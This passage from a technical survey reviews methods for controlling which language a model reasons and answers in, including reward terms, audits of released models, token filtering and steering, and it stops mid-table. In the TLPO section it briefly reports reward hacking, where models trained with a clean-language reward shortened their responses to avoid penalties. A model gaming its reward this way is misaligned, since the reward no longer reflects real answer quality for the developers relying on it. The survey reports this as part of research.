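*LANG* comes closer to this case. Its supervised stage before reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions about the output language. On languages left out of training, the finished models gave more answers that were both correct and in the requested language than strong baselines did. When the team removed the language reward, the traces drifted markedly into English, so the supervised stage alone was not enough to control the language.

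### When the English bonus produced another language

The English bonus had the opposite of its intended effect in eight of the one-language runs. Before training, for example, the smaller Gemma model reasoned in English for 78.1% of Chinese prompts and in Chinese for 5.8%. After training with the English bonus, it reasoned in English for 6.1% and in Chinese for 80.4%. The same model used English less after training with German, French, Japanese, Bengali and Telugu prompts, as did Qwen3-4B-Base with Chinese and Japanese prompts.

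The size of the bonus may be one cause. By the arithmetic given earlier, Chinese traces in the right format earn more on average than English ones if they are correct more than a third more often. They could also earn more with a smaller lead in accuracy if they followed the format more reliably. Neither explanation is certain, and with only one run per setting, chance may have helped one language take over early.

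These runs show that a bonus can fail even when the model already writes mostly in the rewarded language. They also show more clearly how the reasoning language affects accuracy. When the English bonus failed, accuracy was close to that of the models with the prompt-language bonus, and when it worked, accuracy was consistently higher.

### Accuracy when the trace matches the prompt

Dobler and colleagues compared the two bonuses on five models, the three Qwen3 base models and the two Gemma models, excluding the eight runs in which the English bonus had failed. On the languages used in training, the English bonus led by 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model, with an average of 2.8. On the languages left out of training, it led by an average of 4.0 points. Including the eight failed runs reduced these averages to 2.4 and 3.4 points.

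The lead was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. As an example, the table shows how much each bonus improved the smallest Qwen3 base model's accuracy on tasks left out of training, averaged over 11 languages. Before training, the model's average accuracy was 2.5%.

| Training language | Prompt-language bonus | English bonus | Lead for English |
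|---|---|---|---|
| French | +20.0 | +21.6 | 1.6 |
| Spanish | +20.6 | +22.3 | 1.7 |
| Chinese | +19.9 | +22.1 | 2.2 |
| German | +19.9 | +22.5 | 2.6 |
| Russian | +19.8 | +22.6 | 2.8 |
| Japanese | +19.4 | +22.7 | 3.3 |
| Thai | +18.5 | +22.6 | 4.1 |
| Bengali | +17.2 | +21.7 | 4.5 |
| Swahili | +16.2 | +21.6 | 5.4 |
| Telugu | +15.8 | +21.7 | 5.9 |
| All 11 | +19.9 | +22.5 | 2.6 |

When this model was trained with the bonus for reasoning in English, its gains hardly depended on the language of the training puzzles, ranging from 21.6 to 22.7 points. With the prompt-language bonus, they ranged from 15.8 to 20.6.

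A mismatch between training and testing could explain part of English's lead on untrained languages. A model trained to reason in Telugu may reason in German when given a German question, which it was not trained to do. But the mismatch cannot explain the whole lead, because English also led when there was no mismatch, both on the trained languages and in the runs that trained on all 11 languages.

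These leads don't measure the full loss from a language term, because every model in the study received one bonus or the other and none was rewarded only for correctness. The larger losses in the previous section, such as the 8.2 points from Wang and colleagues' language bonus, come from comparisons with models that were free to use any language. In the puzzle study, the reference point is English reasoning, and some models might have done better still without any bonus.

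### Accuracy carries over more easily than language control

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics problems in one language at a time, using either GRPO or supervised examples. To see how this affected accuracy in new languages, they tested the model in ten languages on MGSM, a set of grade-school problems.

| Training language | Supervised, ten-language average | GRPO, ten-language average | GRPO, Bengali only |
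|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 31.8% | 1.2% |
| English | 45.2% | 62.7% | 47.5% |
| Chinese | 46.9% | 66.0% | 48.3% |
| German | 46.3% | 71.5% | 63.3% |

GRPO training on German problems raised accuracy on Bengali problems from 1.2% to 63.3% without any Bengali training data. Some of this gain probably came from learning the required answer format, since the starting model had no instruction training. But supervised training on German problems, which also teaches the format, gave only 28.8% accuracy in Bengali.

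Huang and colleagues found that the model often did not reason in the language of the question, and they name this inconsistency as a possible reason why training in one language helped so many others. If the model can reason in any language, improvements from training on German problems can also apply to Bengali ones.

Requiring a particular language would limit this advantage. Dobler and colleagues note that rewarding Chinese or German reasoning in the earlier study lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The prompts in those runs also forced the language, so the reward may not have caused the whole loss.

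Transfer was also strong in the puzzle study. With the English bonus, training on Spanish puzzles improved accuracy on French puzzles by 24.6 points, compared with 25.6 for training on French itself. Training on all 11 languages improved accuracy in those languages by an average of 23.5 points. It also improved accuracy by 24.2 points in Italian and 26.6 in Korean, which were not in the training data. Swahili depended much more on its own data. Training on Swahili improved Swahili accuracy by 32.2 points, while training on Telugu, the next best language, improved it by 20.5.

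A developer could therefore see large accuracy gains in a new language and wrongly conclude that control of the reasoning language had carried over too, so accuracy and reasoning language need separate tests.

### Skills lost because of the training language

Some models became much worse at tasks outside the training set. The largest losses in the puzzle study were on the three harder levels of PolyMath, a mathematics test in 18 languages. Qwen3-8B solved about 39% of these problems before training. The table shows the change in percentage points, averaged over all 18 languages.

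| Training language | English bonus | Prompt-language bonus |
|---|---|---|
| English | −3.9 | the same run |
| Spanish | −8.6 | no run |
| German | −12.7 | −22.7 |
| Russian | −17.4 | −26.4 |
| Swahili | −25.7 | no run |
| Telugu | −28.5 | no run |
| All 11 | −8.9 | no run |

Only the language of the prompts changes within the column for the English bonus, so the large differences there are effects of the training language. Training on English prompts reduced accuracy only slightly, while training on Telugu prompts made the model lose almost three-quarters of its starting accuracy. Mixing 11 languages, including English, also limited the loss to some extent.

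Tests on familiar tasks would not have shown this loss. The same Telugu-trained model improved on the puzzle types used in its training, by 12.9 points in Telugu and by 5.3 points on average across languages. On easy mathematics, the Qwen3-8B runs with the English bonus gained slightly on average.

Training on Swahili or Telugu led to a narrower loss. The further-trained Qwen3 models became much worse at puzzles that contain English text, such as sorting English words or counting letters, except when the instructions were in the training language. Training on any other language, or on all 11, did not have this effect.

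Most of the base models scored too low at the start to lose much. In the one-language runs with the English bonus, Qwen3-8B-Base rose from about 4% to 21.3% on hard mathematics problems in its training language, while the further-trained Qwen3-8B fell from about 39% to 24.6%. The gap between them shrank from about 35 points to about 3, which suggests that training on puzzles removed much of the advantage the model had gained from Alibaba's later training.

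This difference may also explain why the two studies' results differ. Huang and colleagues started from a base model and found that training on German worked better than training on English even for harder mathematics, with average accuracy of 61.4% for German and 55.7% for English. A developer who starts from a model that already reasons well has more reason to keep some English prompts in the training data.

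### Skills lost because of the language reward

Comparing the two bonuses for the same training language isolates the effect of the reward. When trained on German prompts, Qwen3-8B lost 12.7 points on hard mathematics with the bonus for English and 22.7 with the bonus for German, so the choice of bonus accounts for 10 points of the larger loss. The difference for Russian was 9 points.

In other cases, switching the bonus from English to another language turned a gain into a loss. The smaller Gemma model trained on Swahili prompts gained 13.2 points on easy mathematics in Spanish with the English bonus but lost 8.8 with the Swahili bonus. Averaged over all the untrained tasks, the larger Gemma model gained 5.8 points with the English bonus but lost 2.4 with the Bengali bonus.

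It is hard to predict which combinations will fail. When the two Gemma models swapped languages, neither lost points on average. With the prompt-language bonus, the smaller model gained 2.7 points after training on Bengali, and the larger gained 1.5 after training on Swahili. The choice of bonus barely mattered for Qwen3-8B trained on Chinese, which lost 10.0 points on untrained tasks with the bonus for Chinese and 10.8 with the bonus for English.

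Testing a model only in its training language can also miss these losses. SmolLM3, trained to reason in Chinese, gained 2.0 points on hard mathematics in Chinese but lost 11.9 points in English. With the English bonus, it gained 9.4 points in Chinese and lost only 1.7 in English.

The smaller Gemma model also lost 16.2 points on easy mathematics in English after training to reason in Thai, from a starting accuracy of 53.9%. When trained on the same Thai prompts with the English bonus instead, it gained 3.0 points. The loss may have occurred because the Thai-trained model began to reason in Thai about English questions, as the overall figures for untrained languages would suggest, but accuracy scores alone cannot confirm this.

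Dobler and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a loss of a few points in one Gemma run could easily be chance. In the Greek experiments described earlier, three runs that differed only in random seed varied by 7.7 points. The average lead for English is more reliable because it combines dozens of pairs of runs. The steep losses on hard mathematics are also more reliable because they recur across several training languages.

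The training method may also have made the losses worse. The team used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, while Liu et al. and Huang et al. both used a small one. The team says such a penalty could have reduced the losses but could also have limited the gains. All nine models shared the same training settings, so better settings for a particular model and language might have avoided some of the losses.

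The results also may not apply to open-ended writing or to tasks that require tools, where a model's choice of language could affect answer quality in other ways. The tasks were template-based puzzles, which vary less than real questions and have answers that a program can check.

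## What developers and audits report about released models

Most controlled tests of language terms in the reward use small research models, but some companies have published the rewards they used to train larger models for public release. DeepSeek, Mistral and Tencent describe a language check, while Google describes none for its translation model TranslateGemma. Independent audits have found that released reasoning models still often fail to stay in the requested language, especially on hard problems.

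### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two reasoning models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with GRPO and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single reasoning trace. DeepSeek suspects the mixing came from the base model, which was trained mostly on English and Chinese text.

For the second model, R1, the team added a graded language term:

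$$R_{\mathrm{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning trace}}$$

The team adds this share directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning problems and general requests. A trace for a Chinese question with 900 Chinese words and 100 English ones earns 0.9 points from this term. The formula doesn't scale the term down, so if a correct answer earns 1 point, writing the whole trace in the target language also earns 1 point. Switching entirely to English could then never earn more on average, however much it improved accuracy.

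DeepSeek compared training with and without the language term in the reward. With the term, mathematics results were about the same and coding results were slightly worse. DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning traces they can read.

R1's training included other measures against mixed language. Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Later it collected about 600,000 of the model's own correct solutions for another round of supervised training, leaving out any whose reasoning mixed languages.

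DeepSeek warns that R1 may still reason and answer in English when the question is in a language other than English or Chinese. The mathematics examples in R1's supervised data were mainly in those two languages. If the reinforcement learning prompts were too, the language term in the reward had little chance to train the model to use other languages.

### Magistral

*Magistral* (June 2025) describes Mistral's first reasoning models. In early experiments without a language term in the reward, the outputs often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral wanted the model to reason in the user's language, so it translated 10% of its English training problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.

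The reward software removes formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning trace and the final answer. It then runs a fastText classifier on each of the three texts and adds 0.1 to the reward if all three get the same language label. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of 0. An answer in the right format earns 0.1, plus another 0.9 if it is correct, and loses up to 0.1 if it is too long.

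A correct answer of normal length therefore gets a reward of 1.1 in the user's language and 1.0 in another. A bonus of the same size failed completely in Zhang and colleagues' smaller model. Mistral started from much stronger models, which may have lost less accuracy outside English. Mistral also tells the model in its system prompt to write in the language of the task.

Some detector errors are harmless because the check compares the three labels with each other. If the classifier always labels Serbian as Croatian, a Serbian answer to a Serbian question still earns the bonus. But if a user asks in English for an explanation in Korean, the check would penalize a correct response. It also uses one label for a whole trace, so it could miss the kind of language mixing that Wang and colleagues found in their M-Thinker reproduction.

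Mistral's version of GRPO also changes how much the language bonus matters. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are correct and half are in the user's language. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.05, which gives advantages of ±1. Mistral subtracts the same mean but divides by the standard deviation across a much larger batch. If that were 0.4, the advantages would be only ±0.125, so the bonus would have far less influence on problems the model already solves.

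To test the finished model, Magistral Medium, the team translated the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, into the six training languages. The model always reasoned and answered in the language of the question.

| Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English | 73.6% |
| Spanish | 69.3% |
| French | 68.5% |
| German | 66.8% |
| Italian | 66.7% |
| Russian | 65.0% |
| Chinese | 63.7% |

The gaps between English and the other languages equal one to three questions on the real test. Mistral says the language constraint may be a cause but adds that the base model had roughly similar gaps. This suggests the constraint did not cause most of the difference. The report's ablations cover training subjects, distillation, batch size and the scaling of advantages, but not the language bonus, so they do not measure its effect on scores. Mistral also found that the model could reason in languages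 beyond the six, but gives no figures.

### Hy-MT2

Tencent's *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes a family of models that translate among 33 languages. Their GRPO reward checks language twice. A rule-based filter first gives 0 to any translation with severe repetition or mixed languages, and a prompted language model then judges the rest.

The judge starts from 100 points and subtracts 10 to 20 for each major error and 2 to 5 for each minor one. Using the wrong language is a fatal error, as is failing to translate at all, and either one reduces the whole score to 0. The final reward also includes a length penalty:

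$$r=\max\left(0,\ \frac{S}{100}-\min\left(0.5\,\frac{|L_{\mathrm{ref}}-L_y|}{L_{\mathrm{ref}}},\ 0.5\right)\right)$$

*S* is the judge's score, *L*_ref is the length of the reference translation and *L*_y is the length of the output. Suppose a translation has a major error worth 15 points and a minor one worth 3, and is 20% longer than the reference. Its reward is 0.82 − 0.10 = 0.72. A fluent Korean answer to a request for Chinese should receive 0, even if it preserves the meaning perfectly.

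This works like the WALAR gate, except that a language model has to detect the error, so the gate is only as reliable as that model. The rule-based filter has a different weakness. Tencent wants Hy-MT2 to leave certain words untranslated when asked, so a correct response can contain mixed language, but the description of the filter includes no exception for this.

Tencent uses this reward to train a separate expert model for each group of related languages, then trains a single model to imitate the experts, so the released model learns from the reward only indirectly. On translation among all 33 languages, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 86.89 on xCOMET, compared with 80.98 for its predecessor. The score from a prompted judge rose from 78.30 to 87.23. Tencent also changed the training data and the teacher models, so the language checks may have contributed little to these gains.

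### TranslateGemma

The Google Translate Research Team (2026), in *TranslateGemma Technical Report*, lists five scores that it combined in reinforcement learning:

- MetricX-24, used without a reference
- AutoMQM, a Gemma model trained to mark translation errors, also without a reference
- chrF, computed against a synthetic reference translation
- a prompted judge that marks phrases a native speaker would not write
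- a general reward model that covers reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability

The report does not describe any of these as a language check. The general reward model might still penalize a translation in the wrong language as a failure to follow instructions. Such a translation should also get a lower chrF score, because the reference is in the requested language.

chrF may not be a strong enough safeguard on its own. Google doubled the score to bring it roughly into line with the others. If chrF runs from 0 to 1, a Chinese translation with a score of 0.4 would earn 0.8 points, while a Korean one would earn almost nothing. MetricX can favor the wrong language by more than that, as it did by three points in the doorbell example.

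The supervised data carried a similar risk. For each source text, Google generated 128 translations with Gemini 2.5 Flash and used MetricX to choose the best. If one translation in 1,000 were in the wrong language, 12% of the source texts would have at least one such candidate. A further filter, also based on Gemini, removed badly formatted and erroneous translations, but the report does not mention a language check at this step either.

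The human evaluation shows no sign of a collapse. Professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs, and in seven of them the largest TranslateGemma model did better than the Gemma 3 model it started from. The two models were about equal when translating into German. TranslateGemma did worse from Japanese to English, which Google attributes to mistranslated names. Widespread wrong-language output would have led to much worse ratings, but the evaluation didn't cover the smallest model or most of the 55 language pairs in the automatic tests.

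### Harder problems and sudden changes of language

*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, published in August 2026, tested whether released models stay in the requested language as problems get harder. It used PolyMath, a set of mathematics problems at four difficulty levels, from school mathematics to the hardest olympiad questions. The languages were English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, French, Russian, Swahili and Telugu.

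The researchers asked five reasoning models and three ordinary chat models to reason and answer in the language of the question. They ran each test with three random seeds and measured the language of the trace and the answer separately. The table shows how many of the eight languages fell below 90% consistency at the hardest level.

| Model | Average accuracy | Traces below 90% | Answers below 90% |
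|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 20.3% | 6 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.5% | 6 | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 42.7% | 6 | 7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 32.5% | 6 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 62.3% | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B (chat) | 31.3% | n/a | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct (chat) | 15.6% | n/a | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct (chat) | 50.4% | n/a | 0 |

The answers of the two Qwen3 models and Gemma remained stable in all eight languages, but the Qwen3 reasoning model's traces did not. That model answered Arabic questions in Arabic but never reasoned about them in Arabic at any level.

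Some of the other models changed language abruptly. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of traces in Bengali fell from 97.9% at the easiest level to 1.6% at the next, and the share of answers in Bengali fell from 98.1% to 0.5%. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% even though the problems were harder. In Swahili, the share of traces in the language fell from 89.9% to 1.9%, while accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7%. The model apparently did better once it mostly stopped using Swahili, and such gains can pull a model toward English during training.

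Difficulty may not be the only cause of these sudden changes. The easiest level includes everyday word problems, such as how much a woman earns selling duck eggs. More advanced problems tend to have more formulas and less prose, which might also make a model less likely to continue in the language of the question.

In another test, two models could choose their own reasoning language and only had to answer in the language of the question. At the hardest level, the language consistency of the answers still fell below 90% in six of eight languages for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and in seven for Phi-4-mini-reasoning. Average accuracy barely changed.

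All eight models are small or medium-sized by current standards, and the audit covers only mathematics. It shows that the failure persists in models people can download, but it did not measure the rate in the largest commercial systems.

### Do models follow an instruction about their reasoning language?

Earlier audits found similar problems outside mathematics. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave eight reasoning models general-knowledge questions in 15 languages. Each prompt included an instruction such as "Please always think in German", written in the language of the question. They then used GlotLID to identify the language of each sentence in the reasoning traces. The table shows the share of sentences in the requested language for four of the models.

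| Model | German | French | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95% | 91% | 17% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87% | 5% | 15% | 17% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5% | 10% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Larger models often used the requested language less. The 7-billion-parameter model used French for 91% of its sentences, compared with 5% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. Arabic was an exception, with shares of 69% to 83% for these four models. Qwen3-32B reached 70% in Arabic, although a related Qwen3 model never reasoned in Arabic on PolyMath. The two audits used different tasks and prompts, so a single consistency rate for a model can be misleading.

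Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured mixing on logic puzzles in six languages. Each puzzle had two to eight characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, so adding characters made the puzzle harder without changing the type of problem. Most models mixed languages more in their traces as the puzzles grew harder. This supports the idea that difficulty itself increases mixing, which the PolyMath levels alone cannot establish.

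The team labeled each line's language with fastText, following Marchisio and colleagues' 2024 work on "language confusion". That work introduced the Language Confusion Benchmark, an early standard test of whether chatbots respond in the right language. It examined whole responses without separating reasoning traces from final answers.

Wang, Lange and colleagues found that final answers stayed closer to the language of the question than the traces did. But the 2026 audit found that answers sometimes switched language along with the traces. The audit used harder mathematics problems and focused on smaller reasoning models, which may explain the difference.

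They measured language mixing by entropy, which is 0 when every line is in the same language and rises as the languages become more evenly balanced. A trace entirely in English would score 0 even if the question were in French, so low entropy does not prove that a model used the right language.

### Why comparing models does not isolate the language term

Many of the audited models never trained directly on a developer's language term, so such results can't simply be credited to it or blamed on it. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made its smaller R1 models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, without any reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The language term could affect them only through the examples that R1 wrote.

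Wang, Lange and colleagues compared three of these distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from.

| Starting model | Entropy before | Entropy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Language mixing increased in every pair, although DeepSeek had filtered mixed-language traces out of the reasoning data. The researchers suggest that data mostly in English and Chinese made the models rely more on those languages. R1 scored 0.15, lower than all three distilled models. Its language reward may have helped, but R1 is also far larger and has a different base model.

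Comparisons between DeepSeek's own intermediate models can mislead readers about the effect of the language term. After its first round of reinforcement learning, which included the term, R1 scored 63.5% on the coding test LiveCodeBench, compared with 50.0% for R1-Zero. The gain more likely came from the readable examples that R1 had learned from first, or from other differences in training, than from the language term, which caused a slight loss in DeepSeek's direct test.

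Comparing models from the same developer is only somewhat more informative. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's answers fell below 90% language consistency in six languages, while its chat counterpart's did so in one, so reasoning training may have weakened language control. Both Qwen3 models kept their answers in the requested language, which suggests that reasoning training need not have this effect. But the audit does not report which developers used a language term in the reward, and the models in each pair can differ in their training data as well as their rewards.

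Compressing a model after training can also change its language consistency. The 2026 audit tested compressed versions of its models, which store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory. One compression method, GPTQ, lowered the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's share of Russian traces from 88.9% to 61.4%, while another, AWQ, left it almost unchanged at 86.6%. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, GPTQ raised the share of Chinese traces from 11.3% to 44.2%. A user with a compressed copy could see very different language behavior from what the developer measured, even though average accuracy fell by only 2 to 3 points in each case.

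## Controlling output language without a whole-response reward

A language term in the reward scores the whole response. If a Thai reasoning trace fails the check because of one English phrase, the update also discourages the sound reasoning around it. This could cause part of the accuracy loss described earlier. The other possible cause is that the model reasons less well in Thai. Methods that control language in other ways, such as correcting single words, help separate the two causes.

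### Filtering out stray words as the model writes

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the points where Qwen3-8B slips into another language while translating, in *Language Confusion Gate*. The wrong-language token was the most probable one at 56.74% of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of them.

Always picking the most probable token would therefore fail at more than half of these points. In practice, it only cut the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 4.5% to 4.2%. Removing the wrong-language tokens should work better, because a likely token in the right language nearly always remains, though it may not be the best word. The finding concerns slips in text that is otherwise in the right language, so it may not apply to a model that writes its whole answer in English.

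The team traced some slips to the way the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector *e*ᵢ, and its score depends on that vector's length and on how well its direction matches *h*, the model's internal state:

$$\text{score}_i=\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert\cos(h,e_i)$$

When the directions match equally well, the token with the longer vector gets the higher score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors in the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens in scripts such as Arabic and Thai. Vector length cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

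The Language Confusion Gate (LCG) is a small network that filters tokens as the model generates text. Unlike the gates described earlier, it is not part of a reward.

1. The software sorts the model's vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and all other scripts.
2. The language model, whose weights stay fixed, processes about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages. The software divides each token's score by its vector length and records which groups appear among the top candidates.
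3. LCG learns to predict those groups from the model's internal state.
4. During writing, the software removes candidates from any group that LCG rules out. It never removes symbols or the "other scripts" group, and it always allows the group of the previous word.

The table shows results before and after adding LCG. The stray-character rates and BLEU scores come from translations into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew, Korean and Thai. The accuracy figures come from a knowledge test in five languages.

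| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese | Stray Latin script | BLEU | Knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0%, 0.0% | 4.4%, 0.4% | 13.2, 13.4 | 71.1%, 70.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.0%, 0.4% | 8.4%, 2.9% | 11.3, 12.3 | 46.1%, 46.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.2%, 0.1% | 1.0%, 0.5% | 16.9, 17.1 | 65.0%, 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5%, 0.1% | 12.1%, 2.0% | 12.1, 12.1 | 61.4%, 61.8% |

LCG removed most stray characters with almost no change in quality. On Python problems written in Arabic and Hebrew, the scores of three reasoning models changed by between −1.1 and +0.3 points. LCG cannot stop a model from answering a Thai question in English, because it has to allow another English word after each one. It also cannot tell Spanish from English, because they share a script.

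*Language-Aware Token Boosting* (Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng, 2026) describes a simpler method, which adds a constant α to the score of every token in the requested language's script. This multiplies the odds of choosing such a token by *e*^α and leaves the relative probabilities of the boosted tokens unchanged. If right-language tokens had a combined probability of 30%, an α of 2 would raise it to 76%. An adaptive version adds the constant only when the best right-language and wrong-language tokens have similar probabilities, so the model can still switch languages when a wrong-language token is clearly more probable.

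The team tested Llama 3 8B on news summaries in eight languages. Compared with a model whose prompt named the language, boosting cut the share of wrong-language summaries from 27.3% to 10.4% in Korean and from 9.1% to zero in Chinese. ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, changed by between −0.2 and +1.8 points. The basic version did not slow the model down, but the adaptive version made it about 27% slower.

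### Training on single tokens

Training can also target the exact point of an error. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, developed Token-Level Policy Optimization for this purpose:

1. The model answers a prompt, and the software discards the response if it contains no wrong-language text.
2. Otherwise, a script-based detector finds the first token in the wrong language.
3. The software takes the 16 most probable tokens at that point and has the model continue each one by three tokens, to see which lead to wrong-language text.
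4. A training update lowers the probability of those tokens and raises that of the others.

The advantage of candidate *i* depends on its probability π*ᵢ* and its reward *R*ᵢ:

$$A_i=\frac{\pi_i\,(R_i-\mu)}{Z}$$

Here μ is the probability-weighted average reward, and *Z* makes the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1. Suppose a wrong-language token has a probability of 50% and two right-language tokens have probabilities of 30% and 10%. Their advantages are −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The likelier right-language token's advantage is three times the other's, which helps preserve the model's original preferences. If all 16 candidates were in the wrong language, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing, as in GRPO.

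Choo and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They compared TLPO with supervised training on existing answers and with DPO and ORPO, two preference methods that learn from pairs of whole responses. In each pair, one response had no wrong-language text and the other had some. The table shows the share of clean responses and the average accuracy on general tests, first with English words allowed and then with English counted as an error.

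| Training | Clean, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| Supervised | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

With English allowed, DPO usually lowered accuracy less than its average loss suggests. About 86% of its total loss came from one of the 16 runs, in which Qwen3-8B trained for Japanese fell from 67.81% to 34.44%. Over the other 15 runs, DPO lost an average of 0.35 points and TLPO 0.31, so TLPO's main advantage in accuracy was avoiding this one collapse. TLPO also had a poor run, losing 2.57 points with Llama in Arabic.

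When English counted as an error, even TLPO lost about 2 points. Choo and colleagues attribute the loss to the role of English in the models' knowledge and reasoning. The loss suggests that a finer training signal does not fully remove the trade-off.

The team also tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for a clean response and −1 for any other. Llama's and Ministral's responses quickly became much shorter, and Gemma's shrank to about three-quarters of their original length. Only Qwen3-8B's stayed the same length. Shorter responses have fewer words that could be in the wrong language. If each word had a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong language, a 500-word response would be clean 61% of the time and a 100-word one 90%. The shortening is a clear case of reward hacking, but the reward had no term for answer quality, so a reward that included one might not have the same problem.

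### A whole-response score that ranks answers

Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026), in *LaCoMSA*, still score whole responses, but they use the scores only to decide which response in a pair is better. The method needs no outside scorer or language detector:

1. The model writes ten responses to each prompt, with versions of the prompt in English, Spanish, Russian, German and French.
2. The software takes a vector for each response from a middle layer of the model, where texts with the same meaning are close together in any language. The quality score *r* is the response's average similarity to the English responses.
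3. A second vector, from the last layer, gives a language score φ. This is the response's similarity to typical text in the requested language minus its similarity to typical English text.
4. The final reward is

$$R=\sigma\big(0.5\,(\varphi-r)\big)\,r$$

where σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

5. DPO trains the model to prefer responses with higher rewards, and the process can then repeat.

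For example, suppose a Spanish response to a Spanish prompt has *r* = 0.80 and φ = 0.2, while an English response has *r* = 0.85 and φ = −0.2. The English response ranks higher on quality alone. With the language factor, the rewards are 0.34 for the Spanish response and 0.32 for the English one, so the Spanish response ranks higher. Because DPO uses only the ranking, even this small difference is enough to make the Spanish response the preferred one in training.

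The team trained a version of Llama 3 8B for two rounds, with and without the language factor. The win rate is how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's responses to those of GPT-4-Turbo, adjusted for response length.

| Model | Right language | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.62% | 12.27% |
| Without the language factor | 20.47% | 6.37% |
| With the language factor | 90.78% | 19.08% |

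Without the factor, the model switched almost entirely to English. With it, results on four general tests changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points, so a whole-response score does not necessarily damage other abilities. The language figures are more convincing because they come from a detector that was not used in training.

In the same experiment, a judge's scores again failed to reflect wrong-language output. After two rounds of training without the language factor, only 14% of the model's responses to Russian prompts on a conversation test were in Russian. GPT-4o still gave these responses overall an average of 7.78 out of 10, up from 6.01 before training.

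### Steering the model's internal state

Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, change the model's language without changing its weights. They run translations of the same sentences through the model and average its internal vectors for each language, separately at every layer. Subtracting the average over all languages removes most of the shared meaning and leaves a language vector *r*. To move an answer from the prompt's language *s* to the requested language *t*, the software adds a vector of length α at every layer:

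$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{r_t-r_s}{\lVert r_t-r_s\rVert}$$

When the prompt is already in the requested language, it uses *r*ₜ alone. The table shows results before and after steering when the requested language differed from the prompt's language. An answer counts as correct only if it is also in the requested language.

| Model | English prompts, right-language lines | Mostly other prompts, right-language lines | Mostly other prompts, correct answers |
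|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.0%, 97.9% | 33.1%, 93.7% | 16.6%, 25.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3%, 95.2% | 58.0%, 88.1% | 27.8%, 32.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81.8%, 94.5% | 35.7%, 76.1% | 17.9%, 27.4% |

For Llama, right-language output rose by about 61 points but correct answers rose by only 9, so many of the answers in the new language must have been wrong. A trained version, ReCoVeR+, reached 40.6% correct with 91.4% of lines in the right language. Output language alone therefore doesn't explain the low accuracy, although the 4,400 training examples may also have taught Llama to answer questions better.

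The paper's title claims no loss in task performance, and this mostly holds when the prompt and the answer share a language. Qwen's accuracy rose by 0.9 points and Gemma's fell by 0.2, but Llama's fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. Llama's scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test changed by at most 0.4 points in each of five languages. Llama only had to give the letter of the answer, so the test did not measure how steering affects longer reasoning.

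### Accuracy when only the language changes

In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) tests reasoning more directly. Srivastav gave 200 easy science questions to Qwen3.5-2B and switched its reasoning from English to Chinese, either with a prompt or by adding a language vector.

| Condition | Responses with Chinese reasoning | Answers in a valid format | Accuracy |
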